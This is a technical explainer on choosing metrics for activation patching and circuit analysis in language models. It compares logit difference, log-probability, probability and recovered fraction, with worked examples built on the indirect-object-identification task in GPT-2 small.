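# Choosing metrics for activation patching and circuit analysis in language models: logit difference, log-probability and recovered fraction

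## What a patching experiment measures

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. An experimenter runs a language model on two prompts, copies some internal values (activations) from one run into the other, and measures how much the model's prediction changes. If it changes a lot, the copied values probably carried information the prediction depends on. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, and researchers have used it to study how models recall facts, do arithmetic and pick the right name to finish a sentence.

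There is more than one reasonable way to measure how far patching moves a model's prediction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared several metrics on the same models and found that the choice of metric could change which components looked important. Much of that disagreement comes from the last few steps of a model's computation, which convert internal values into probabilities.

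### How a model arrives at a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token position in the prompt. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, a set of attention heads, working in parallel, moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

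Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original encoding of the token plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If h is the vector after a layer, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP layer adds, then

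h(after) = h(before) + a + m

After the final layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix called the unembedding. The product is one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and these raw scores are the logits. Since the vector is a sum, the logits are sums too. Each head and each MLP layer contributes its own amount to the logit of "Mary", its own amount to the logit of "John", and so on. (A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the vector, so the accounting is only approximately additive.)

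Logits can take any value. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits 5, 1 and 3. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 20.1. Dividing each by their sum, 171.2, gives probabilities of about 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A token's probability can therefore rise without any change in its own logit if a competitor's logit falls.

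The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It equals the token's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. For "Mary", this is 5 − 5.143 = −0.143. A log-probability of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1.

### The task with two names

Experiments of this kind need a behaviour with a clear right answer, and the most closely studied is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A simple procedure can find this answer by identifying the names, dropping the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. The paper traces most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, perform the last step by attending from the end of the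 prompt to the remaining name and copying it to the output.

GPT-2 small's measured performance on the task already depends on the metric. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

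The first two figures are consistent. A gap of 3.56 in logits makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one, so most of the remaining 51% of the probability must be on tokens that are neither name. The logit difference between the two names doesn't depend on those tokens. The correct name's probability does, and so does accuracy if it requires the correct name to have the highest logit in the entire vocabulary.

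### Save, overwrite, score

A patching experiment on this task starts with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, with "Mary" as its answer. The corrupt prompt swaps a single word, so that the second half reads "Mary gave a drink to" and the answer becomes "John". The basic procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupt prompt and record the logits.
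3. Run it on the corrupt prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation, such as the output of one head, with the value saved in step 1. Everything downstream of that point recomputes from the new value.
4. Score the output and compare it with the score from step 2.
5. Repeat from step 3 for the next component.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) uses almost exactly this pair of prompts and patches the residual stream at every layer and token position. In the early layers, the patch at the second mention of the subject, the only word that differs between the prompts, restores the clean answer. In the late layers, the patch at the final position does. The position that matters changes around layers 7 and 8, which fits the IOI circuit well, since the four heads that Wang and colleagues say move this information are in those two layers.

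The experiment locates only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English, both contain two names and both call for a name as the next word. A head that detects any of this does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however important it is to the model. Researchers often choose a close pair of prompts for this reason, but it means the result always depends on the contrast between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of one IOI sentence that each trace something different. For instance, exchanging the two names' roles traces which name is the indirect object, while replacing every name with an unrelated one traces all the components relevant to the task.

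Adding noise to the original prompt can produce a corrupt run without a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", until the model could no longer recall the fact. Zhang and Nanda later repeated a version of this experiment on GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a peak in the patching effect in the middle layers two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in a different subject. They suspect that noise of this size pushes the model into states unlike those produced by ordinary text, and they recommend swapping tokens instead.

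### Two directions, two different answers

The procedure above, which copies clean activations into a corrupt run, is called denoising. Copying corrupt activations into a clean run is called noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary for it. The two methods often give different lists of components.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why denoising and noising can find different components. Component C drives the output and takes input from two earlier components, A and B. Suppose first that C needs both inputs (an AND gate). In a corrupt run, restoring only A or only B does nothing, because the other is still corrupt. Restoring C brings the answer back, so denoising finds only C. In a clean run, corrupting any one of the three components breaks the output, so noising finds them all.

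Now suppose that C needs only one of the two (an OR gate). Restoring either A or B in a corrupt run is enough to restore C, so denoising finds all three. Corrupting only A or only B in a clean run does nothing, because the other still supplies what C needs, so noising finds only C.

| Circuit | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone | Direction that finds A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect | Output breaks | Noising |
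| C = A OR B | Output restored | No effect | Denoising |

Heimersheim and Nanda also invented a less abstract AND gate, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words, while denoising picks out only the neuron. The neuron's clean value was computed from clean inputs, so patching it in restores the result of the earlier steps. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the relevant information passes through a component, but not that the component computed it.

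Many components fit neither gate, because their contributions add together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this third case an ADDER gate. They sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small on the IOI task by which direction detects them. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. They checked the sorting by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one barely changed the output at OR gates, but did about as much damage as removing two at AND gates. The OR gates almost always joined heads that perform the same function, as one would expect if the model keeps spare copies. Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss some of those copies.

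In the best-known case, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the gap between the two names fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in its own setup: removing the three heads changes a gap of 2.57 by just 0.28. Removing the name movers together with eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

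Whether the backups "switch on" is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that heads like these already push against the main signal in the intact model, by a fixed proportion, and that removing the signal simply removes the push. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fit that description. If they are right, an OR gate is a poor picture of the mechanism, but noising a name mover still makes it look less important than it is. Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from other work, which would leave a noticeable effect, but much less remains in the IOI case.

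A better score can't fix this, because every score based on the output is zero when a patch doesn't change the output. The choice of score matters when the output does change, which in practice is most of the time. With the gates, a behaviour is either present or absent, but in a real model a typical patch shifts the logits part of the way.

### Ranking components and judging circuits

Researchers use scores for two different jobs. The first is search. Someone who doesn't yet know where a behaviour comes from patches components one at a time, perhaps all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and looks for the ones that stand out. Zhang and Nanda, for example, count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average effect. A score used for search needs to pick up small effects, because many heads each contribute only a little, and a score that changes only when the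 model's top answer flips will show no effect for most of them. The units hardly matter, since multiplying every effect by the same constant doesn't change the ranking.

The second job is to test a circuit after someone has proposed it. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out a task. Researchers leave the proposed circuit intact and ablate everything else, replacing the other activations with values that lack the relevant information. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains.

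The crudest kind of ablation sets activations to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar of the task but have no single right answer, so the average preserves the information that a name belongs in a position but not which name it is. Other options are to add noise or to use activations from a single corrupt prompt. In the second case, ablation is the same as noising. The choice of ablation can change a circuit's score considerably.

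Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and measured a logit difference between the two names that differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46. They describe this as 87% of the model's performance. This closeness between the isolated circuit's score and the full model's is called faithfulness.

A score used to report a percentage like that needs a zero point, a maximum and a meaningful distance between them, which a score used only for ranking does not. Heimersheim and Nanda think the choice of score matters less at this stage, because the answer should be close to yes or no and all reasonable scores should agree. That seems right for a circuit that recovers nearly everything. Their argument is less reassuring at 87%, where someone has to decide whether the missing 13% is negligible or means that part of the circuit is missing. The score can also be part of how a circuit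 is defined. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers "a substantial fraction of the full model's performance", and acknowledges that what counts as a circuit then varies with how one measures faithfulness.

### Where the scores came from, and an example

Meng and colleagues scored their experiments on facts by the probability of the correct answer. On average over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single clean vector, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, raised it by 8.7 points. Probability was a natural choice because a noised prompt has no answer of its own. If the subject is the Space Needle, for example, there is no obvious wrong city to compare with Seattle.

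In the IOI task, the obvious wrong answer is the other name in the sentence. Wang and colleagues traced and tested their circuit using the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen incorrect one. The average logit difference was 3.56. They also reported the probability of the correct name.

The same three-token vocabulary can be used to compare these scores and the others that followed. On the clean prompt, where "Mary" is correct, the logits for "Mary", "John" and the third token are 5, 1 and 3. On the corrupt prompt, the logits for "Mary" and "John" are swapped. Copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupt run makes all three logits 3.

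| Run | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Probabilities (Mary, John, the) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 1, 3 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 |
| Corrupt | 1, 5, 3 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 |
| Corrupt with denoising patch | 3, 3, 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The patch clearly had an effect. The model no longer favours "John", and "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as before. But the model doesn't favour "Mary" either, and a model that had lost all information about the sentence could produce the same three equal probabilities. The standard scores disagree on how much of the clean behaviour the patch restored.

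## Logit difference: what it isolates, and which tokens to compare

The patch restored half of the logit difference lost between the clean and corrupt runs. With "Mary" as the correct token and "John" as the incorrect one, the logit difference is 5 − 1 = 4 in the clean run, 1 − 5 = −4 in the corrupt run and 3 − 3 = 0 after the patch. "Mary" counts as correct in all three runs, even though the corrupt prompt calls for "John", so a negative value means the model favours the corrupt prompt's answer.

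The logit difference is also the difference between two log-probabilities. Both contain the logarithm of the same softmax total, Z, which cancels:

log P(Mary) − log P(John) = (logit of Mary − log Z) − (logit of John − log Z) = logit of Mary − logit of John

In the clean run, the difference is −0.143 − (−4.143) = 4. Exponentiating it gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so "Mary" is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as "John". Like the difference, a single logit doesn't depend on the other tokens, but it has no fixed zero, so adding the same amount to every logit would change it without changing the model's predictions.

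### A fixed direction in the residual stream

The unembedding holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream vector, h. The logit difference is therefore the dot product of h with the difference between the vectors for "Mary" and "John". That difference, d, is the same for every prompt. Since h is a sum of component outputs, the score is too (leaving normalisation aside for a moment):

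logit difference = d · h = d · (output of component 1) + d · (output of component 2) + ...

Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. A head whose output points along d raises the "Mary" logit relative to the "John" logit, and one whose output points the opposite way lowers it. The breakdown covers only direct effects on the output. A head can also change what later heads do, and those indirect effects need not be additive.

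Heimersheim and Nanda argue from this that logit differences are a natural unit for transformers. Their example is a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the probabilities the model already assigned. They add that the argument fails for a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

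Layer normalisation, the step just before the unembedding, complicates the sum. It subtracts the mean of the entries of h, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Everything except the division is linear, so the gain and the mean can go into d and the bias into a constant b:

logit difference = (d · h) / σ + b

Within one run σ is fixed, so the contributions still sum exactly after each is divided by it. But σ depends on h, so changing a component's output can change σ too. Suppose d · h is 40, σ is 10 and b is 0, which gives a logit difference of 4. A head that supplies 8 of the 40 seems to contribute 0.8. If removing the head also lowers σ to 9, the new logit difference is 32/9, or 3.56, and the head's true direct effect is only 0.44. Removing a component that adds nothing along d can also change the logit difference. If this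 lowered σ from 10 to 8, the logit difference would rise from 4 to 5.

Heimersheim noted in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) that, because of the final normalisation, a direction in the residual stream does not translate directly into a change in the logits. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the error this causes for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They compared each head's contribution at a fixed σ with its true direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output and recomputing σ. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned the model to run with a constant in place of σ, which made its predictions only slightly worse, and the discrepancy fell to zero. These figures are for the logit of the correct next token in ordinary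 text. Some of the error may be common to all tokens and would then cancel in a logit difference.

Some neurons seem to work mainly through σ. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Such a neuron scales every logit difference, so patching it can change the score even though the neuron doesn't directly raise either name's logit relative to the other.

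The logit difference in a patched run still comes from the model's real outputs, because the run recomputes σ and everything else downstream of the patch. Treating that difference as a sum of separate contributions is the only approximate step.

### What cancels and what doesn't

On an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small does more than work out who receives the drink. *Attribution Patching* notes that the model also detects that the text is in English, predicts that the next word is a name and favours names that have already appeared. These processes should raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" about equally, so they should barely change the logit difference.

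Zhang and Nanda recommend the metric partly for this reason. They imagine a head that boosts the logits of all names, which affects the output but not the choice between them. If such a head added 2 to both names' logits in the clean run of the three-token example, the logits would go from 5, 1 and 3 to 7, 3 and 3. The logit difference would still be 4, but the probability of "Mary" would rise from 0.867 to 0.965.

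The cancellation is useful only for studying the choice between the names. To find out how the model predicts that a name comes next, a researcher would have to compare "Mary" with a word that isn't a name.

The logit difference still includes any constant advantage one name has over the other. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda found that the constant b alone favours "John" by about 1 logit, when the total logit difference was only about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts in which each name is correct once removes this bias. Subtracting the corrupt run from the patched run also removes it, because b is the same in both, so it doesn't change the measured effect of a patch. The bias matters when someone reports raw logit differences or compares them between prompts.

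### Choosing the comparison token

The IOI task has an obvious wrong answer, but in many tasks the researcher has to pick one. The usual choice is the answer to the corrupt prompt. When the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupt prompt is "The Colosseum is in", Zhang and Nanda compare "Paris" with "Rome". They keep "Rome" as the comparison token when they corrupt the prompt with noise instead. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also compares the two prompts' answers, and measures the strength of the signal by subtracting the corrupt run's logit difference from the clean run's. In the three-token example, this gives 4 − (−4) = 8.

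This choice suits the experiment because the information that differs between the prompts determines which of the two tokens is correct. However, the logit difference can't show whether some other token has a higher logit than both. For example, a patch could raise "Paris" above "Rome" while "London" has the highest logit of the three.

One alternative is to compare the correct answer with its strongest competitor. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, fix a set of candidate answers for each task and compute a margin, the logit of the right candidate minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The candidates are the two names for IOI, 14 argument names for completing Python documentation, and the whole numbers from 0 to 99 for subtraction. A positive margin means the model picks the right candidate. They needed a score that showed this because they were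 studying the model's mistakes.

The margin is less suitable for measuring the effect of a patch, though, because the strongest competitor can change from one run to the next. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 3 and two wrong answers have logits of 5 and 4, so the margin is −2. A patch that lowers the 5 to 2 improves the correct answer's position against that competitor by 3. The margin improves by only 1, to −1, because the other wrong answer is now the strongest. When the competitor changes like this, the score no longer corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, and the effects of separate components no longer add. Choosing the strongest competitor in an unpatched run and keeping it for every other run avoids this.

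### Several right or wrong answers

Some tasks have more than one right answer. In the Greater-Than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue it with a two-digit number above 41. There are 58 right answers (42 to 99) and 42 wrong ones (00 to 41).

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that subtracting the summed logits of the wrong answers from those of the right answers doesn't work, because logits are not normalised. If there are 16 more right answers than wrong ones, adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 16 without changing any probability.

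Taking the mean logit of each side solves that problem, since a constant added to every logit now cancels. Several papers use a version of this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies a model that rates its own confidence in one of ten classes, and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the class the model originally chose. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean over all four options of a multiple-choice question. The reason given is that a component can support the right answer by lowering the wrong ones. (That paper contrasts its measure with "simple logit difference", which there seems to mean the change in a single answer's logit. The term doesn't always refer to a comparison between two tokens.)

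Hanna and colleagues call the difference in means "not entirely satisfying". They don't elaborate, but one problem is that a mean gives every token the same weight, including those the model would almost never produce. Suppose two right answers have logits of 6 and 0, and one wrong answer has a logit of 4. The mean for the right answers is 3, so the score is −1 and the model appears to favour the wrong answer. Yet the right answers together are about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging can also hide a strong competitor. If the logit of one of nine alternative classes rises by 4.5, their mean rises by only 0.5.

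Hanna and colleagues switch to a difference in probabilities for these tasks. It is also possible to stay in logits by exponentiating them, adding up each side and taking the logarithm of each total:

score = log(sum of exp(logit) over right answers) − log(sum of exp(logit) over wrong answers)

Dividing both sums by Z turns them into probabilities, and Z cancels as before. The score is therefore the logarithm of P(any right answer) / P(any wrong answer), the log-odds between the two sets. In the example, it is log(e⁶ + e⁰) − 4 ≈ 2.0, so the right answers together are about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the wrong ones. With one token in each set, the score reduces to the ordinary logit difference.

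The log-odds have drawbacks too. The most probable tokens in each set dominate the sum, so the residual-stream direction that raises the score varies from prompt to prompt, and contributions don't add as they do for two fixed tokens. The mean keeps a fixed direction. When the sets differ in size, the log-odds are also nonzero even if all tokens are equally probable. They would be log(58/42), or 0.32, in the Greater-Than example, and −2.2 for one confidence class against nine others. The mean is better for attributing a score to components, and the log-odds are better for stating which set of answers the model favours.

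| Score for two sets of answers | Unaffected by adding a constant to all logits | Fixed direction in the residual stream | Matches the odds between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of summed logits | Only if the sets are the same size | Yes | No |
| Difference of mean logits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Difference of log-summed exponentials | Yes | No | Yes |

### Answers longer than one token

Many answers, such as long numbers and some country names, span more than one token. *Beyond Patching* uses only the first token of each answer. This is simple and keeps the usual properties of the logit difference, but it fails if both answers begin with the same token, because the difference is then always zero.

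*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, scores whole answers instead. The model receives the answer one token at a time, and the score is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. The difference between the two answers' scores replaces the logit difference.

The difference in log-probability between two answers equals their logit difference when each answer is a single token, but not for longer answers. The first tokens of both answers follow the same prompt, so they share one softmax total, which cancels. The second tokens follow different text, so each has its own softmax total. These don't cancel, and the score again depends on words that appear in neither answer. This may not matter much in practice. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, traced how Gemma-3-4B follows rules like "if the number is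 greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". When they repeated the experiment with two-token answers such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog", using much the same scoring, they located the test of the condition at about the same depth as with single tokens. But the first tokens differed in every pair, so the experiment didn't cover answers that the first token alone can't distinguish.

### When damage looks like recovery

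A patch that carries no information about the right answer could also restore the half that was restored in the three-token example. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that the same is true of IOI, where setting all the logits to zero would "recover" 50% of the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why this is a particular risk in denoising. The corrupt run usually gives a high probability to the corrupt prompt's answer, so any patch that damages the model indiscriminately and pushes its output towards uniform will lower that probability and raise the logit difference.

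The most useful warning sign is a sharp drop in log-probability, which does not appear with a three-token vocabulary. There, a uniform output gives "Mary" a probability of one third, which is higher than in the corrupt run, but with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens it would give "Mary" only about 0.00002, a log-probability of about −10.8. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the correct name still had an average probability of 0.03 after they swapped the names, which corresponds to a log-probability of −3.5. A uniform output would therefore raise the logit difference but sharply lower the log-probability.

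The table below uses invented numbers for a vocabulary of GPT-2's size. In the corrupt run, "Mary" has a probability of 0.01, "John" has 0.55 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.44. Each of the three patches brings the logit difference from −4 to 0.

| Run | P(Mary) | P(John) | log P(Mary) | log P(John) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 0.01 | 0.55 | −4.6 | −0.6 | −4 |
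| Patch raises only the logit of "Mary" | 0.36 | 0.36 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Patch lowers only the logit of "John" | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 0 |
| Patch makes the output uniform | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | −10.8 | −10.8 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers individually. Here the log-probability of "Mary" reveals the uniform output. It is less helpful for the patch that lowers only the logit of "John", where it rises by 0.8 even though the logit of "Mary" hasn't changed, because the probability that "John" loses goes to all the other tokens. The two logits would show what happened, as long as they have a common zero point between runs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) provides one by subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary from every logit before comparing them.

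A component that lowers the score for "John" may be a real part of the mechanism rather than a false positive, because the simple procedure for the IOI task includes dropping the repeated name. Reporting the two answers' scores separately shows which one changed, but the researcher still has to decide whether the task requires that change.

The size of the risk depends on the corrupt prompt. Hanna and colleagues report GPT-2 small's average logit difference on clean and corrupt prompts for several tasks, so we can calculate how much of the gap between the two a logit difference of zero would cover.

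| Task | Clean | Corrupt | Share of the gap covered at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, with the second "John" replaced by a third name | 3.80 | 0.03 | −1% |
| Country for a given capital, with another capital as the corruption | 6.12 | −6.72 | 52% |
| Pronoun after a stereotyped profession, with "man" or "woman" as the corruption | 0.88 | −3.22 | 79% |

The corrupt IOI prompts leave the two original names about equally likely, so flattening the output does not raise the recovered fraction. In the pronoun task, the clean prompts produce a mild preference for the stereotyped pronoun, while the corrupt prompts produce a strong preference for the other one. A model with no preference between "he" and "she" would therefore seem to have recovered 79% of the behaviour.

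A logit difference clearly above zero is better evidence when the corrupt value is negative, because a uniform output can't produce it. Zero isn't an exact threshold, because a damaged model might fall back on how common each word is rather than a uniform output, and the constant that favours "John" over "Mary" is about 1 logit.

Changing the comparison token can also help. For the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Nanda suggests that comparing "Paris" with "Berlin" might be the most principled choice. "Berlin" isn't the answer to either prompt, so the corrupt run has no strong preference for it that a damaging patch could remove. Nanda also gives an example in which log-probability alone is misleading. Suppose "Rome" has a logit of 100 in the corrupt run and every other token has 0. If a patch cuts "Rome" to 0, the log-probability of "Paris" rises from about −100 to −10.8, even though the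 logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" stays at 0. However, this comparison will also miss a component whose function is to suppress "Rome".

Thavarasa and Sukumar use a cruder safeguard. They count a patch as flipping the model's answer only if the two possible answers together have a probability of at least 0.30. Under this rule, a control patch using a random vector of matched size flipped the answer only about 2% of the time. Of the three invented patches in the table, only the one that raises "Mary" would pass. The patch that lowers "John" would fail, so a fixed threshold can exclude real suppression as well as damage.

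The same problem arises in noising, where the logit difference starts positive and damage pulls it towards zero. *Attribution Patching* warns that performance can break for uninteresting reasons, such as the model being pushed into a state it would never normally reach. We would expect the logit difference to fall to zero whether the patched component is necessary or the patch has done general damage, but a fall well below zero means the model has switched to the corrupt prompt's answer.

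In their comparison of metrics, Heimersheim and Nanda give only the logit difference a plain "yes" for false positives when a patch breaks the model. They still trust it most when metrics disagree, because it isolates the choice under study, is roughly linear in the residual stream and registers partial effects that don't change the model's top answer. They also recommend computing several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model. A higher logit difference isn't always better, because a circuit's can be larger than the full model's, as Conmy and colleagues note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

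Preferring logit difference seems right for ranking components on closely matched prompts, where most patches are small and unlikely to severely disrupt the output. Logit difference gives weaker support to a claim such as "this patch restored half of the behaviour". If it is −4 on the corrupt run and 4 on the clean run, a model with no information about which answer is correct would have a logit difference of 0, which counts as half recovered.

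## Log-probability, probability and accuracy: where each stops responding

In the three-token example, the patch that restored half of the logit difference restored about three quarters of the log-probability of "Mary" and just over a third of its probability.

| Score | Corrupt | Patched | Clean | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −4.14 | −1.10 | −0.14 | 76% |
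| Probability of "Mary" | 0.016 | 0.333 | 0.867 | 37% |

All three scores are computed from the same logits. They give different results because a given change in a logit moves each score by a different amount. For log-probability and probability, that amount depends on how likely the correct token already is.

### The slope of each score

Let x be the logit of the correct token, and hold every other logit fixed. If S is the sum of the exponentials of those other logits, the probability of the correct token is

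p = exp(x) / (exp(x) + S)

The logit difference is x minus a constant, so it rises by exactly as much as x does. Its slope is 1 everywhere.

The log-probability is x − log(exp(x) + S). The derivative of the second term is exp(x) / (exp(x) + S), which is p, so the slope of log-probability is 1 − p. The slope of log-probability is also the slope of probability divided by p, so the slope of probability is p(1 − p).

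| | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
| Corrupt run, p = 0.016 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| Patched run, p = 0.333 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Clean run, p = 0.867 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Log-probability rises almost one-for-one with the correct token's logit while that token is unlikely, then flattens as the token's probability p approaches 1. Probability is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1 and steepest at p = 0.5, where its slope with respect to the logit is 0.25.

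These slopes apply to small changes, but larger ones follow the same pattern. The next table shows the effect of adding 2 to the correct token's logit from five starting points. The logit difference rises by 2 in every row.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 points | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.9 points | 1.94 |
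| 0.15 | 0.57 | 41.6 points | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 38.1 points | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | 0.9 points | 0.01 |

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

On a single prompt, probability and log-probability rank the patches in the same order, from most harmful to most helpful, because every patched run has the same baseline and log-probability rises whenever probability does. The two metrics can give different results once a researcher averages over prompts, adds up effects over layers or counts only effects above a cutoff, and most experiments do at least one of these. The logit difference can rank patches differently from both even on one prompt, because it compares the correct token with one other token rather than with the whole vocabulary.

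### Saturation

Suppose the clean logit of "Mary" were 9 instead of 5. The logit difference would double from 4 to 8, but the log-probability would rise only from −0.143 to about −0.003, and the probability from 0.867 to 0.997. Log-probability and probability hardly change, despite the model's much stronger preference for "Mary", because both are saturated.

Saturation can also make independent components look redundant. Suppose two heads each supply 4 of the 9 logits. Noising either head alone lowers the log-probability by 0.14, which is easy to dismiss. Noising both lowers it by 2.24, eight times the sum of the separate effects. The logit difference falls from 8 to 4 and then to 0, so the heads' effects add, even though the log-probability makes them look like an OR gate.

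Heimersheim and Nanda plot several scores for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15. The probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. The log-probability levels off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. Someone who plotted only the rank would probably choose a different layer as decisive than someone who plotted only the probability.

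The problem is worse for methods that rely on gradients. Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of every patch from the slope of the score at a single point, instead of running each patch. Nanda notes in *How to Think About Activation Patching* that if an activation starts in a flat region and the patch moves it to a steep one, the estimate will be close to zero even though the real effect is large. To avoid this, the variant that Hanna and colleagues designed in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* averages the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs, so a flat region at one end matters less.

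When patches are small, attribution patching estimates are about equally accurate for probability and log-probability. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measured the relative error of attribution patching on neurons in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and the errors for the two metrics differed by at most 0.03%. This is expected, because a small change in a probability p is p times the change in its logarithm, and the factor p cancels when the error is expressed as a proportion of the effect.

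### Names in general, or this name

Log-probability and probability also respond to changes that don't affect the choice between the two names. Suppose a noising patch lowers the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 2 in the clean run, from 5 and 1 to 3 and −1, while the third token's logit stays at 3. The logit difference is still 4, but the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.87 to 0.50, and its log-probability from −0.14 to −0.70.

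Splitting the log-probability into two parts shows where the loss comes from:

log P(Mary) = log P(Mary or John) + log P(Mary, given that it is one of the two)

The second part depends only on the logit difference and is −0.02 both before and after the patch. The first part falls from −0.12 to −0.68, so the entire drop in log-probability comes from the model becoming less likely to produce either name.

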